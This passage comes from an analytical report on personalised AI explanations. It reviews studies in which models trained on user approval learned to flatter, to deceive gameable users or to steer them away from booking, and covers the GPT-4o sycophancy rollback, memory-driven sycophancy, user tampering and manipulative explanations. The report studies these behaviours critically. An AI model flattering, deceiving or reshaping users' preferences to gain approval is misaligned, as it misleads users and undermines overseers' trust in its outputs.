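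An operator who looked at averages would probably not notice the problem. Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the training, and when only 2% of users could be gamed, they showed no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried to correct the fault during training, with mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the published tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in several settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

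The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their own settings unrealistic. The experiments show that models can learn to find gameable users if they exist, but not how common such users are or how real people would react. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real people who were judging answers to factual and coding questions.

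### Feedback from real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot on heart reactions from its users, who left a heart on about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared a version that ignored hearts with versions that gave them a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the 0.3 version received 28% more.

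The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both heart-trained versions, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. According to the paper's introduction, the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the paper's own comparison contradicts this.

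The heart predictor also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely react warmly to them. Ruth is likewise unlikely to send a heart however well the bank explains why it refused her loan, so a system trained on hearts would be rewarded more for softening the news than for making the reasons clear.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports other ways thumbs-up data mislead a learner. Users often skip a clarifying question and react only to the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups undervalues these questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when polite flattery is common. The developers judged predicted thumbs-ups unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses. This reduces the effect of the bias but doesn't remove it. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of several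 responses also amplifies whatever is over-represented among the high scorers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

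The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and better use of memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the loan example, this corresponds to raising b. OpenAI also reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

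Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the users' reactions. The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the training had helped to produce.

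By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. An earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

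This is the clearest case of the mechanism in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but the account comes from the company itself. It does not measure the sycophancy or separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes.

### What profiles do to agreement

A profile can increase sycophancy without any further training, because the language model reads it along with the question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 US students, who averaged 90 queries each. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts to an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. A response counted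 as sycophantic if another language model judged that it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
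| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. In three of the models, conversations unrelated to the student also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points. So part of the increase comes from the instruction or from the added text, and an operator could reduce it by changing the instruction.

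*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants use memories when they shouldn't. It has 1,700 questions based on long dialogues involving 20 people, and it compares six models with and without memory. Adding memory lowered overall scores by between 26% and 61%. Only a third of the overall score concerns sycophancy, and the rest covers irrelevant or repetitive use of personal details. When a question contained a factual error related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

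Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved notes even when the question was unrelated to them, and that the models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, adjusted for length. Filtering or compressing the retrieved notes helped only a little and often made useful personalisation worse.

### What a memory leaves out

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to how memory systems write their notes. Its benchmark, MIST, consists of invented conversations in which a user expresses a scientific or medical misconception, or a moral norm that would justify a wrong action. The model then answers a question on the subject. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model got right without any context but now answers with the user's wrong option.

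GPT-5.2's rate on the moral questions was 5.7% when it could read the whole conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% when it had notes from three commercial memory systems instead. On the science questions, its rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems.

The notes tend to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view and 42.1% when it had criticised that view. The rate fell to 6.9% only when the user admitted the mistake. At the bank, a colleague might show the officer that recent missed payments do predict default. If she did not agree, the profile might record only that she objects to counting them.

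The fault arises when the system writes the notes, so Bensal and colleagues tried to correct it at that step. In these tests, Mem0's rate on the moral questions started at 41.0%.

- A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5%, but also slightly reduced the accuracy of recall on a separate test.
- Including the assistant's side of the conversation in what Mem0 processed reduced it to 20.3%.
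- Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8%, about twice the rate with the full conversation.

The last two did not harm recall. But including the assistant's side often made Mem0 record the correction as one of the user's own beliefs, and the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old.

### Where the pressure to agree comes from

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses one measure to compare three possible sources of sycophancy. The measure counts only inappropriate agreement, so agreeing with a correct claim does not count as sycophancy.

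The first source is people's choices between responses, which many researchers blame. Across three public datasets, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was justified, which weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery. But a bias limited to some cases can still do harm. For invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the response they prefer, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of annotators and rebalancing the data so that it does not push models to agree with claims that need correcting.

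The second source is automated judges, which are language models that score responses during training. The researchers had a language model write scoring rules for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rule for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". A small model trained on these rules agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on rules for the opposite values. The researchers picked these 20 values because the values seemed likely to reward agreement. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A bank that uses a language model to score its explanations for empathy should therefore check what the scoring rule rewards.

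The third source, the profile, had the largest effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Agreement rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. When a long conversation separated the profile from the question, the total increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points. The study suggests leaving the profile out, or summarising it differently, when a task calls for correction.

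These results do not show that any model is immune. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly in the study by Jain and colleagues, but its successor, GPT-5.2, became more sycophantic both on MIST and in the 14-model comparison. The effect sizes vary too much between tests to predict what would happen in a particular product.

### From answers to explanations

Most of these experiments score answers, advice or opinions. At the bank, the lending model has already refused Ruth, so a system that only explains the refusal can please the officer only by choosing what to mention and how to phrase it.

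A second experiment by Jain and colleagues comes closer to this. They asked two models to explain one possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students then rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference by itself. But the better a model could infer a student's politics, the more closely its explanations matched them, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the inference was very accurate. A model can achieve this without saying anything false, by picking a policy the student is likely to favor. The models were not explaining decisions they had made, so the experiment could not test faithfulness.

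None of these studies gave a model a fixed decision to explain and recorded which decisive factors it left out for which reader. It is therefore still unknown whether a profile makes explanations of decisions more selective, how often this happens, and whether the reader then decides worse. Silva and colleagues did find that a system that followed only people's preferences led them to accept more wrong advice, but the system chose among prepared forms of explanation and could not learn to omit anything.

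### Changing what the person wants

Feedback gaming leaves a person's preferences unchanged, but a system can also get better ratings by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. They simulated a system that recommends political content and plans ahead to maximise engagement. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later ones.

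In the loan example, planning ahead changes which explanation the system shows. Suppose the officer's b is 0.5, so explanation B gets a rating of 0.90 and A gets 0.85. A system that maximises today's rating shows her B. Now suppose that a month of one-sided explanations would make her less tolerant of disagreement and raise her b to 1, so that A would get 1.3. A system that counts future ratings would show her A from the start, because ratings would be 0.05 lower on each file for a month but 0.40 higher on every file afterwards.

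The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find such a strategy when one exists. It does not show how easily real people's opinions change, because Kasirzadeh and Evans designed the simulated users so that recommendations could shift their opinions. There is also no good evidence yet of the effect in language models. Williams and colleagues tried training over longer conversations and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, which they attributed to unstable training.

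The problem is the objective, and the simplest fix is to reward only the current response, which removes the incentive to accept a lower rating now to make the user more compliant later. This doesn't stop preferences from shifting by accident, and it conflicts with OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight, since a user whose preferences have changed to suit the system may still be satisfied.

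An operator also can't simply ban explanations that change what people want. An officer who learns from explanation B that recent missed payments predict default may stop objecting to them, and her ratings will rise for a good reason. The ratings would look the same if her preferences had changed for a bad reason, so the bank would have to test whether she now judges files with known outcomes better than before.

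## Personalised explanations used to persuade or to conceal

A system can start leaving out unflattering facts without anyone intending it, but a provider can also choose what to leave out. Ruth wants the loan, or at least to know how to qualify for one. The bank may want her to buy another product, or to accept the refusal without complaining. It can use what it knows about her to explain the refusal clearly, but also to find the explanation most likely to make her do what it wants.

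### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing people means giving them what they need to reach their own conclusion, without pushing them towards a particular one. Persuading them means trying to get them to make a particular choice by giving reasons they can assess and reject. Manipulating them also means seeking a particular choice, but by misleading them or exploiting a weakness.

The first question to ask about an explanation is whether the provider is trying to bring about a particular choice. If so, the second is whether the explanation depends on reasons the person can assess, or on something they don't know or can't easily resist.

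Suppose the bank earns a commission when a refused applicant signs up for a partner company's debt plan. Ruth has 24 payments of €500 left, which come to €12,000. The plan would replace them with 48 payments of €300, or €14,400, so it would cost her €2,400 more. The bank could write to her in three ways:

- **Informing:** "You would have qualified with debt payments of €300 a month, with an income of €2,800, or with eight more months without a missed payment."
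- **Persuading:** The bank gives the same three options and adds: "We suggest our partner's plan, which would cut your payments to €300 straight away. It would cost you €2,400 more in total, and we would earn a commission."
- **Manipulating:** "With debt payments of €300 a month, you would have got the loan. Our partner's plan can bring them down to €300 straight away." The bank picks this version because Ruth's profile suggests that she worries about delays and rarely looks for alternatives.

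Every sentence in the third letter is true, but the letter works because Ruth doesn't find out that the plan costs more or that she could qualify by waiting. With the second letter, she can weigh a quick loan against €2,400 and decide for herself.

Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi, in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, draw a similar line between persuasion and manipulation. People who have been persuaded can reconstruct why they decided as they did and recognise the reasons as their own, while people who have been manipulated may be unable to. Carli and colleagues count an explanation as manipulative if it is incorrect or biased, or if it is correct but serves a different goal from the one the person agreed to. The third letter fits the second description, since Ruth wanted to know how to qualify and the bank told her only about the way that earns it money.

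They also argue that we should judge the technique rather than its effect. If Ruth throws the third letter away, the bank has still tried to manipulate her. This rule is practical because it is very hard to prove what made a particular person decide. They add that manipulation can work even when it is not hidden. A countdown clock beside the offer might rush an anxious applicant even if the bank admitted that the deadline was arbitrary.

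We can't always tell from a letter's wording which kind it is. Even the informing letter has to put one option first. A bank with no debt plan to sell might also send the third letter's first sentence to everyone with above-average debts, because it has found that most people can act on it. To distinguish this bank from one that is selling a plan, we need to know what other explanations were available and how each bank chose among them.

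### The disagreement problem

A decision usually has many possible explanations to choose from. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) examines the disagreement problem, in which different explanation methods, or even a single method, can give different explanations of the same decision. One cause is that a complex model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision, so each method relies on its own assumptions about what counts as a reason.

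Goethals and colleagues give the example of an applicant from an Australian credit dataset whom a model refused. Eight counterfactual algorithms each found a change that would reverse the decision. One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the figure for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. They conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. This slightly overstates the result, because four of the features, including sex, appear only in the explanation that changes everything, which would be useless to an applicant. But a provider with something to hide needs to keep a feature out, and this was easy, as seven of the eight explanations left out sex.

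A provider can tamper with the training data, or alter a biased model so that standard methods such as LIME and SHAP make it look harmless. Goethals and colleagues concentrate on three easier strategies, which leave the data and the model alone:

1. Switch to another method. If a simplified copy of the model reveals an awkward pattern, the provider can publish a type of chart in which the pattern is less visible.
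2. Change the settings. A bank that wants to sell a debt plan would compare Ruth with someone who only just qualifies, because that comparison puts her debts first.
3. Run the method again. Some algorithms return several explanations, or a different one each time, and the provider can keep the one it likes. If an algorithm picked one of Ruth's three counterfactuals at random, the bank would have an 87% chance of getting the one about debt within five runs.

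All three produce explanations that are technically correct. Goethals and colleagues point out that switching methods from one customer to the next could attract attention, because a chart looks different from a counterfactual. An adaptive explanation system removes this safeguard because its users expect different people to get different kinds of explanation, so they can't tell from a switch whether it serves the provider or the reader.

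### Who gains and who is harmed

Goethals and colleagues group providers' motives into avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and increasing profit. Their scenarios cover seven aims.

| Provider's aim | Example | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide discrimination ("fairwashing") | A bank favours one demographic group but tells a refused applicant that double the income would have been enough. | Applicants who could have contested the decision |
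| Avoid blame | A manufacturer attributes a self-driving car's accident to human error. | Future passengers, and anyone wrongly blamed |
| Spread propaganda | A group that wants stricter immigration rules has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. It highlights language skills and leaves out government support. | The public, who get a distorted picture |
| Deter unwanted applicants | An employer gives older applicants advice that they cannot act on. | The applicants, who lose a fair chance to improve |
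| Sell advertising | A rejected job applicant learns that knowing Python would have led to an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course. | Applicants who had a better option |
| Steer people towards profitable actions | A healthcare provider favours explanations that point to expensive treatments. | Patients |
| Keep users engaged | A platform gives each group explanations that fit its beliefs. | Society, as groups grow further apart |

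Most of these schemes work even if everyone gets the same explanation. Deterring applicants and keeping users engaged are exceptions, because they require the provider to know something about each recipient, which a profile supplies. Suppose another applicant has the same figures as Ruth, but the bank would rather have him as a customer. It could tell him to wait eight months and tell Ruth to earn €400 more, knowing from her profile that she cannot get a raise. The lending model gives both applicants 37 points, so an auditor who examined only the model would find that it treats them equally.

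These are scenarios, not documented cases. Goethals and colleagues also consider well-intentioned providers, who might avoid explanations that reinforce a stereotype. They doubt a company should be free to make that decision without oversight.

In the 2026 journal version of *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens and colleagues list cherry-picking as one of seven root causes of harmful explanations. In their example, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked to borrow $100,000 less. The bank deliberately withholds the much simpler explanation that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

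A provider can also have good reasons to withhold information. The same paper describes a credit card company that explains why it flagged a payment, for instance because the amount was exactly $500. Fraudsters can learn from this to avoid round amounts. Keeping that rule secret protects other customers, whereas hiding the role of gender protects only the bank and stops the applicant from challenging the decision. Martens and colleagues leave the frequency and severity of such harms to future research, so the concern rests on what providers could do and what they stand to gain.

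### Misleading explanations and belief

False explanations are easier to study than selective ones. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2025) tested false explanations on 589 people in the United States. Each participant rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Some labels were wrong, and the explanations for those argued for the wrong answer.

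| Effect on belief, in points on the scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

A wrong verdict alone caused most of the harm, and adding an explanation increased that harm by a little under half. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many people already leaned towards the right answer, so honest explanations had less to change. The researchers had not included this comparison in their preregistered analysis.

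When an explanation for a false headline did not logically support its verdict, belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower than when it did, which is enough to cancel the explanation's added effect. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, so the explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

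The experiment shows that a fluent false explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers generated several explanations for each headline and filtered them for quality. The results for headlines also seem to come from only about half the participants. The paper reports 11,780 headline ratings, which is about 295 people rating 20 statements twice each. The explanations gave reasons for believing a headline, whereas an explanation of Ruth's refusal would describe how a model had reached a decision.

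Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, apply the concern to explanations of a system's own output. They call an explanation misleading if it is both inaccurate and persuasive, and they distinguish two kinds of inaccuracy. An explanation can get a fact wrong, for example by telling a fan of *Casino Royale* that *The Bourne Identity* is recommended "because it is also in Paris". It can also be unfaithful, meaning that it gives a reason the system did not use, even if that reason is true of the film. This happens if a system recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people with similar tastes liked it, but the explanation cites the film's spy hero.

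Maes and colleagues note that a provider might do this to make the system look more advanced or more respectful of privacy. With a profile of each person, the provider could do it selectively. Someone who has objected to tracking could get an explanation about spy heroes, while everyone else gets one about similar users. That person, who cares most about how the system uses personal data, would then have the least accurate idea of it.

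Maes and colleagues' definition is useful for designers because it separates two things to measure, accuracy and the change in what people choose. But it is narrower than the test that Carli and colleagues propose. If nobody believes an inaccurate explanation, Maes and colleagues would not call it misleading, while Carli and colleagues would still object to a provider's attempt to deceive. The paper by Maes and colleagues also presents an argument rather than an experiment. It cites Danry and colleagues for the claim that personalisation greatly increases persuasive power, but Danry and colleagues did not personalise anything. They prepared one deceptive explanation per headline and showed everyone the same text.

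### How much personalisation adds

Much of the evidence on personalised persuasion by language models comes from tests of whether a model can change someone's political opinions. The best-known evidence of a clear gain from personalisation comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025). *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises their result: GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was debating.

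Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study and found that personalisation had a small effect. The study covered 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues (*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 2026). *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models received people's demographic data or initial attitudes, and that the researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments: instructions in the prompt, further training on examples, and a personalised reward model. Personalisation mattered little compared with the model's size, its later training and the rhetorical strategy it was told to use.

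The two results are compatible. A model that beats human debaters might have beaten them without any personal information, so to measure how much the information contributed, researchers have to compare the same model with and without that information. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, describe how this comparison changed the conclusion in a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, every participant received personalised answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group without personalised answers and found no significant difference.

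The effect may also depend on what the message is tailored to. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study by Matz and colleagues (2024), in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality or political ideology. The matched messages influenced people more than unmatched ones in marketing, political and health appeals. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring a message to age or gender will not help if people don't regard that trait as important to who they are. An adaptive explanation system records what a person reads, asks and accepts. This record could be more useful for persuasion than demographic data, but these studies did not test that kind of profile.

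The subject is also new. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly personalised the persuasion. Three papers from 2026 extend the evidence beyond politics, with mixed results.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. A provider with an inaccurate profile of someone may therefore persuade them less than one that sends everyone the same message.

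In a study of personal advice, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of their questionnaire answers, and the third's had no personal information. How close people felt to the model, and how useful and competent they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. If it leads people to reveal more, it could give a provider more material for later persuasion, even if it makes any single message only slightly more persuasive.

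Yazan and colleagues' study comes closest to the subject of adaptive explanations. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning flood barriers, and asked whether to approve a risk budget that experts had recommended. Participants then questioned an AI assistant, which gave everyone the same arguments against the experts' view. For some participants, it explained these arguments with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the assistant was neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

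Tailoring made the neutral assistant less persuasive. It lowered participants' confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the untailored neutral assistant did. Warmth alone had almost the same effect. An assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as one that was neither. Among people who had first approved the budget, 54 to 60% rejected it after the conversation, and neither tailoring nor warmth had a detectable effect on their decisions.

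The 7-point difference needs to be replicated, since the sample was too small to detect effects of that size reliably. The assistant also announced that it was tailoring its explanation to the person's background, which may have made some people suspicious, and its analogies added about 21 words that gave no information about the budget. A provider that wanted to persuade people would avoid both. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people defer to an AI assistant more readily than to an expert, but the experiment can't establish this because nobody heard the same counterarguments from a human and everyone heard the assistant last.

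In one earlier study they cite, explanations that matched people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. In another, people relied less on a language model that imitated the way they spoke. Choosing different reasons for different people may therefore be more persuasive than putting the same reasons in familiar terms. Munduku and Negre, who only reordered sentences, found no reliable effect on acceptance.

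Even a small effect from tailoring messages can be worth a lot to a provider, though the evidence doesn't suggest that a profile makes any message irresistible. If tailored letters led just one more refused applicant in a hundred to take the debt plan, a bank that sends 100,000 refusals a year would sign up 1,000 more people, who would pay an extra €2.4 million at €2,400 each. Removing the profile would not remove the danger, because the deceptive explanations in the MIT experiment worked without one.

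A provider may also gain from keeping its persuasion hidden. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. When the chatbot disclosed the advertisements, people trusted it less and found them more intrusive. A bank that hides its motive for recommending the debt plan may therefore keep more trust than one that recommends it openly, at least until its customers find out.

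### Tailoring as good teaching

Defenders of adaptive explanations can reply that good teachers also tailor what they say. A teacher might use penalty kicks to explain percentages to a pupil who loves football, and leave out the awkward cases until the pupil is ready for them. The teacher is using knowledge of the pupil to choose what to include, but few people would call that manipulation.

The comparison holds when both sides want the same thing. Goethals and colleagues adopt Bordt and colleagues' distinction between cooperative settings, where the parties share a goal, and adversarial ones, where their interests can conflict. A bank's data scientists benefit from many explanations to choose from when they look for faults in their own model. The designers of the Quarto system likewise had nothing to sell to the people who learned the game. Even Ruth and the bank share some goals, since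 both benefit if she can read the letter easily. The bank can adapt its vocabulary and examples to her without giving itself an advantage.

The comparison with teaching fails when the provider profits from a particular conclusion. The bank earns a commission if Ruth believes there is only one way to qualify, whereas the maths teacher earns nothing if a pupil thinks a problem can be solved only one way. Pupils also learn about the awkward cases later, and they can ask another teacher or check a textbook, but Ruth may get a single letter and never discover what the bank left out.

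Carli and colleagues propose a stricter rule for persuasive systems, "adaptivity to the interaction, not to the user". The system would respond to the doubts and objections a person raises in the conversation, not to a profile of their personality and inclinations. This would stop the bank from exploiting what it knows about Ruth's worries. But if the rule banned stored profiles altogether, the bank could not remember that a customer needs large print or that an officer already knows the model. The rule also relies on people knowing what to ask about.

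It may be better to look at what people believe after reading their explanations. Suppose the bank sends Ruth a short letter in plain language and sends the full points formula to a retired mathematics teacher with identical finances. If both can then say which factors counted against them and that eight months of on-time payments would be enough, the bank has taught them the same thing in two ways. But if only the teacher learns that on-time payments would be enough, because the bank thought Ruth was more likely to buy the debt plan, the bank has manipulated Ruth.

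## What to keep fixed, who controls the rest, and how to test it

For Ruth and the retired teacher to learn the same things from different letters, the bank has to decide beforehand what those things are. It also has to decide who may change everything else, keep a record of what it told each of them, and test whether they understood.

### A core that everyone gets

The bank can split each explanation into a core, which every recipient gets, and a form, which may vary. For Ruth's refusal, the core could read:

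"We refused your loan. Our model used your income (€2,400 a month), your debt payments (€500 a month) and the time since your last missed payment (nine months). Compared with our average applicant, income and the missed payment counted most against you. You would have qualified with €400 more income, €200 less in debt payments or eight more months without a missed payment, though we may change the model before you next apply. If a figure is wrong, you can ask for a review."

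This takes fewer than 90 words. It lists the data, so Ruth can spot an error. It names both factors that would have reversed the decision if they had been average, and every change that would have been enough on its own. It also includes a warning about whether the same figures will be enough in eight months, which she can't infer from the figures themselves. If the bank recommends its partner's debt plan, the extra €2,400 and the commission belong in the core too.

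The form can then suit the reader. Ruth might see the three options as a list, and the teacher might get the points formula as well. A blind applicant could hear the same text. The loan officer could see the core as one short line above the cases of three similar applicants.

It isn't always obvious what counts as form. Replacing "€200 less" with "slightly less" takes away Ruth's target, even though it looks like a change of vocabulary. A practical rule is to list the questions the core should let readers answer, and to treat a change as form only if they can still answer all of them.

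Sentence order needs particular care, since Munduku and Negre found large differences in comprehension after only reordering sentences. Carli and colleagues argue that the most important information should come first because people's attention fades. They suggest ranking the information with a human-rights impact assessment, which would link each right at stake to the explanation that helps protect it. For Ruth, this might move the sentence about a review from the end to the beginning.

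The fixed core makes explanations repetitive for frequent users. The officer will see the same elements thirty times a day, including some she knows by heart, because the system may shorten them but not drop them. No experiment seems to have compared a fixed core with unrestricted adaptation, so nobody knows how much the repetition slows people down or how many omissions the core prevents.

### Tone and facts in OpenAI's Model Spec

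Developers of general assistants have to make a similar split. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone and style to the context without being asked. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can change them. OpenAI wants a request for a different factual stance to be visible, so that the facts don't change with the mood of a conversation.

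Under this rule, an assistant could give the loan officer shorter answers because she writes short messages, but it could not leave out missed payments just because she has complained about them. The rule would still let her ask outright for a one-sided account, which the bank's core would not allow.

The rule also leaves the bank some control. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order of authority since September 2025, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. A bank that builds its explanation system on an OpenAI model is a developer, so its instructions outrank the officer's. OpenAI promises never to use system messages (standing instructions to the model) to intentionally compromise objectivity, but the promise covers only OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, and does not bind a bank that wants to promote a debt plan.

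The Model Spec covers only the model, and OpenAI lists memory among the product features outside it. This matters because much of the extra sycophancy in the memory experiments came from notes that a separate program wrote. OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

OpenAI does not claim that its models always follow these rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested several models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document. GPT-4o's responses complied 72% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses. It scored each one five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

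Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations occur. The prompts are also simple and everyday, and longer conversations are planned but not yet included. The test therefore can't show whether a model's account of the facts would drift over months with the same officer.

*SpecEval* (2025) audits models against the rules their own providers have published. One model writes test prompts for each statement in a provider's document, another answers them, and the researchers measure how well the answers comply. A bank could test its explanation system in the same way, with a set of prompts for each required element of its core.

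### Whose preference prevails

Suppose the officer wants the missed payment off her screen, Ruth wants exact figures, the bank wants to keep its thresholds private, and an auditor wants to see everything. The bank could put its own wishes first, put the user's first, or weight everyone's wishes and look for a compromise. Silva and colleagues' balancing rule mixes two goals in this way for one person, but a mixture makes less sense between people with opposed interests. If the system showed the missed payment in half the files, the applicants in the other half would be worse off because of the compromise.

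It is clearer to assign each question to one party.

| Question | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the core contains | The bank, within the law and after outside review | The bank can gain from omissions, and applicants bear the harm. |
| Length, order and wording around the core | The reader | The reader knows best what is usable. |
| Medium, such as audio or large print | The reader, always | An explanation that someone can't read is useless. |
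| Which details stay secret | The bank, if an outsider can check its reasons | Some details help fraudsters, and others only embarrass the bank. |
| Which records to inspect | The auditor | The bank could otherwise pick flattering samples. |

Under this division, the officer can have similar applicants shown at the top of her screen, but she can't remove the missed payment. Ruth can have a shorter letter, but it must still include the core. She doesn't have to read all of it.

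OpenAI's order of authority ranks the parties who give instructions, so it would not settle the officer's case. When the officer asks an assistant about Ruth's file, the bank is the developer and the officer is the user. Ruth gives no instructions, so her interests depend on the rules that protect third parties and on the default of objectivity, which the officer or the bank can override. A bank that uses such an order in its own system has to add the affected person to it.

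### Steering by questions

People can steer an explanation without any stored profile. Sokol and Flach (2020) built Glass-Box, a voice and chat assistant that explains loan decisions by a decision tree trained on German credit data. Their paper is also called *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, like the one by Arya and colleagues. A user plays one of ten fictional applicants, can change the applicant's details, and can ask four kinds of question:

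- "Why?" returns the shortest available counterfactual.
- "Why despite?" returns a counterfactual that doesn't change the features the user names. Ruth could use it to rule out a raise.
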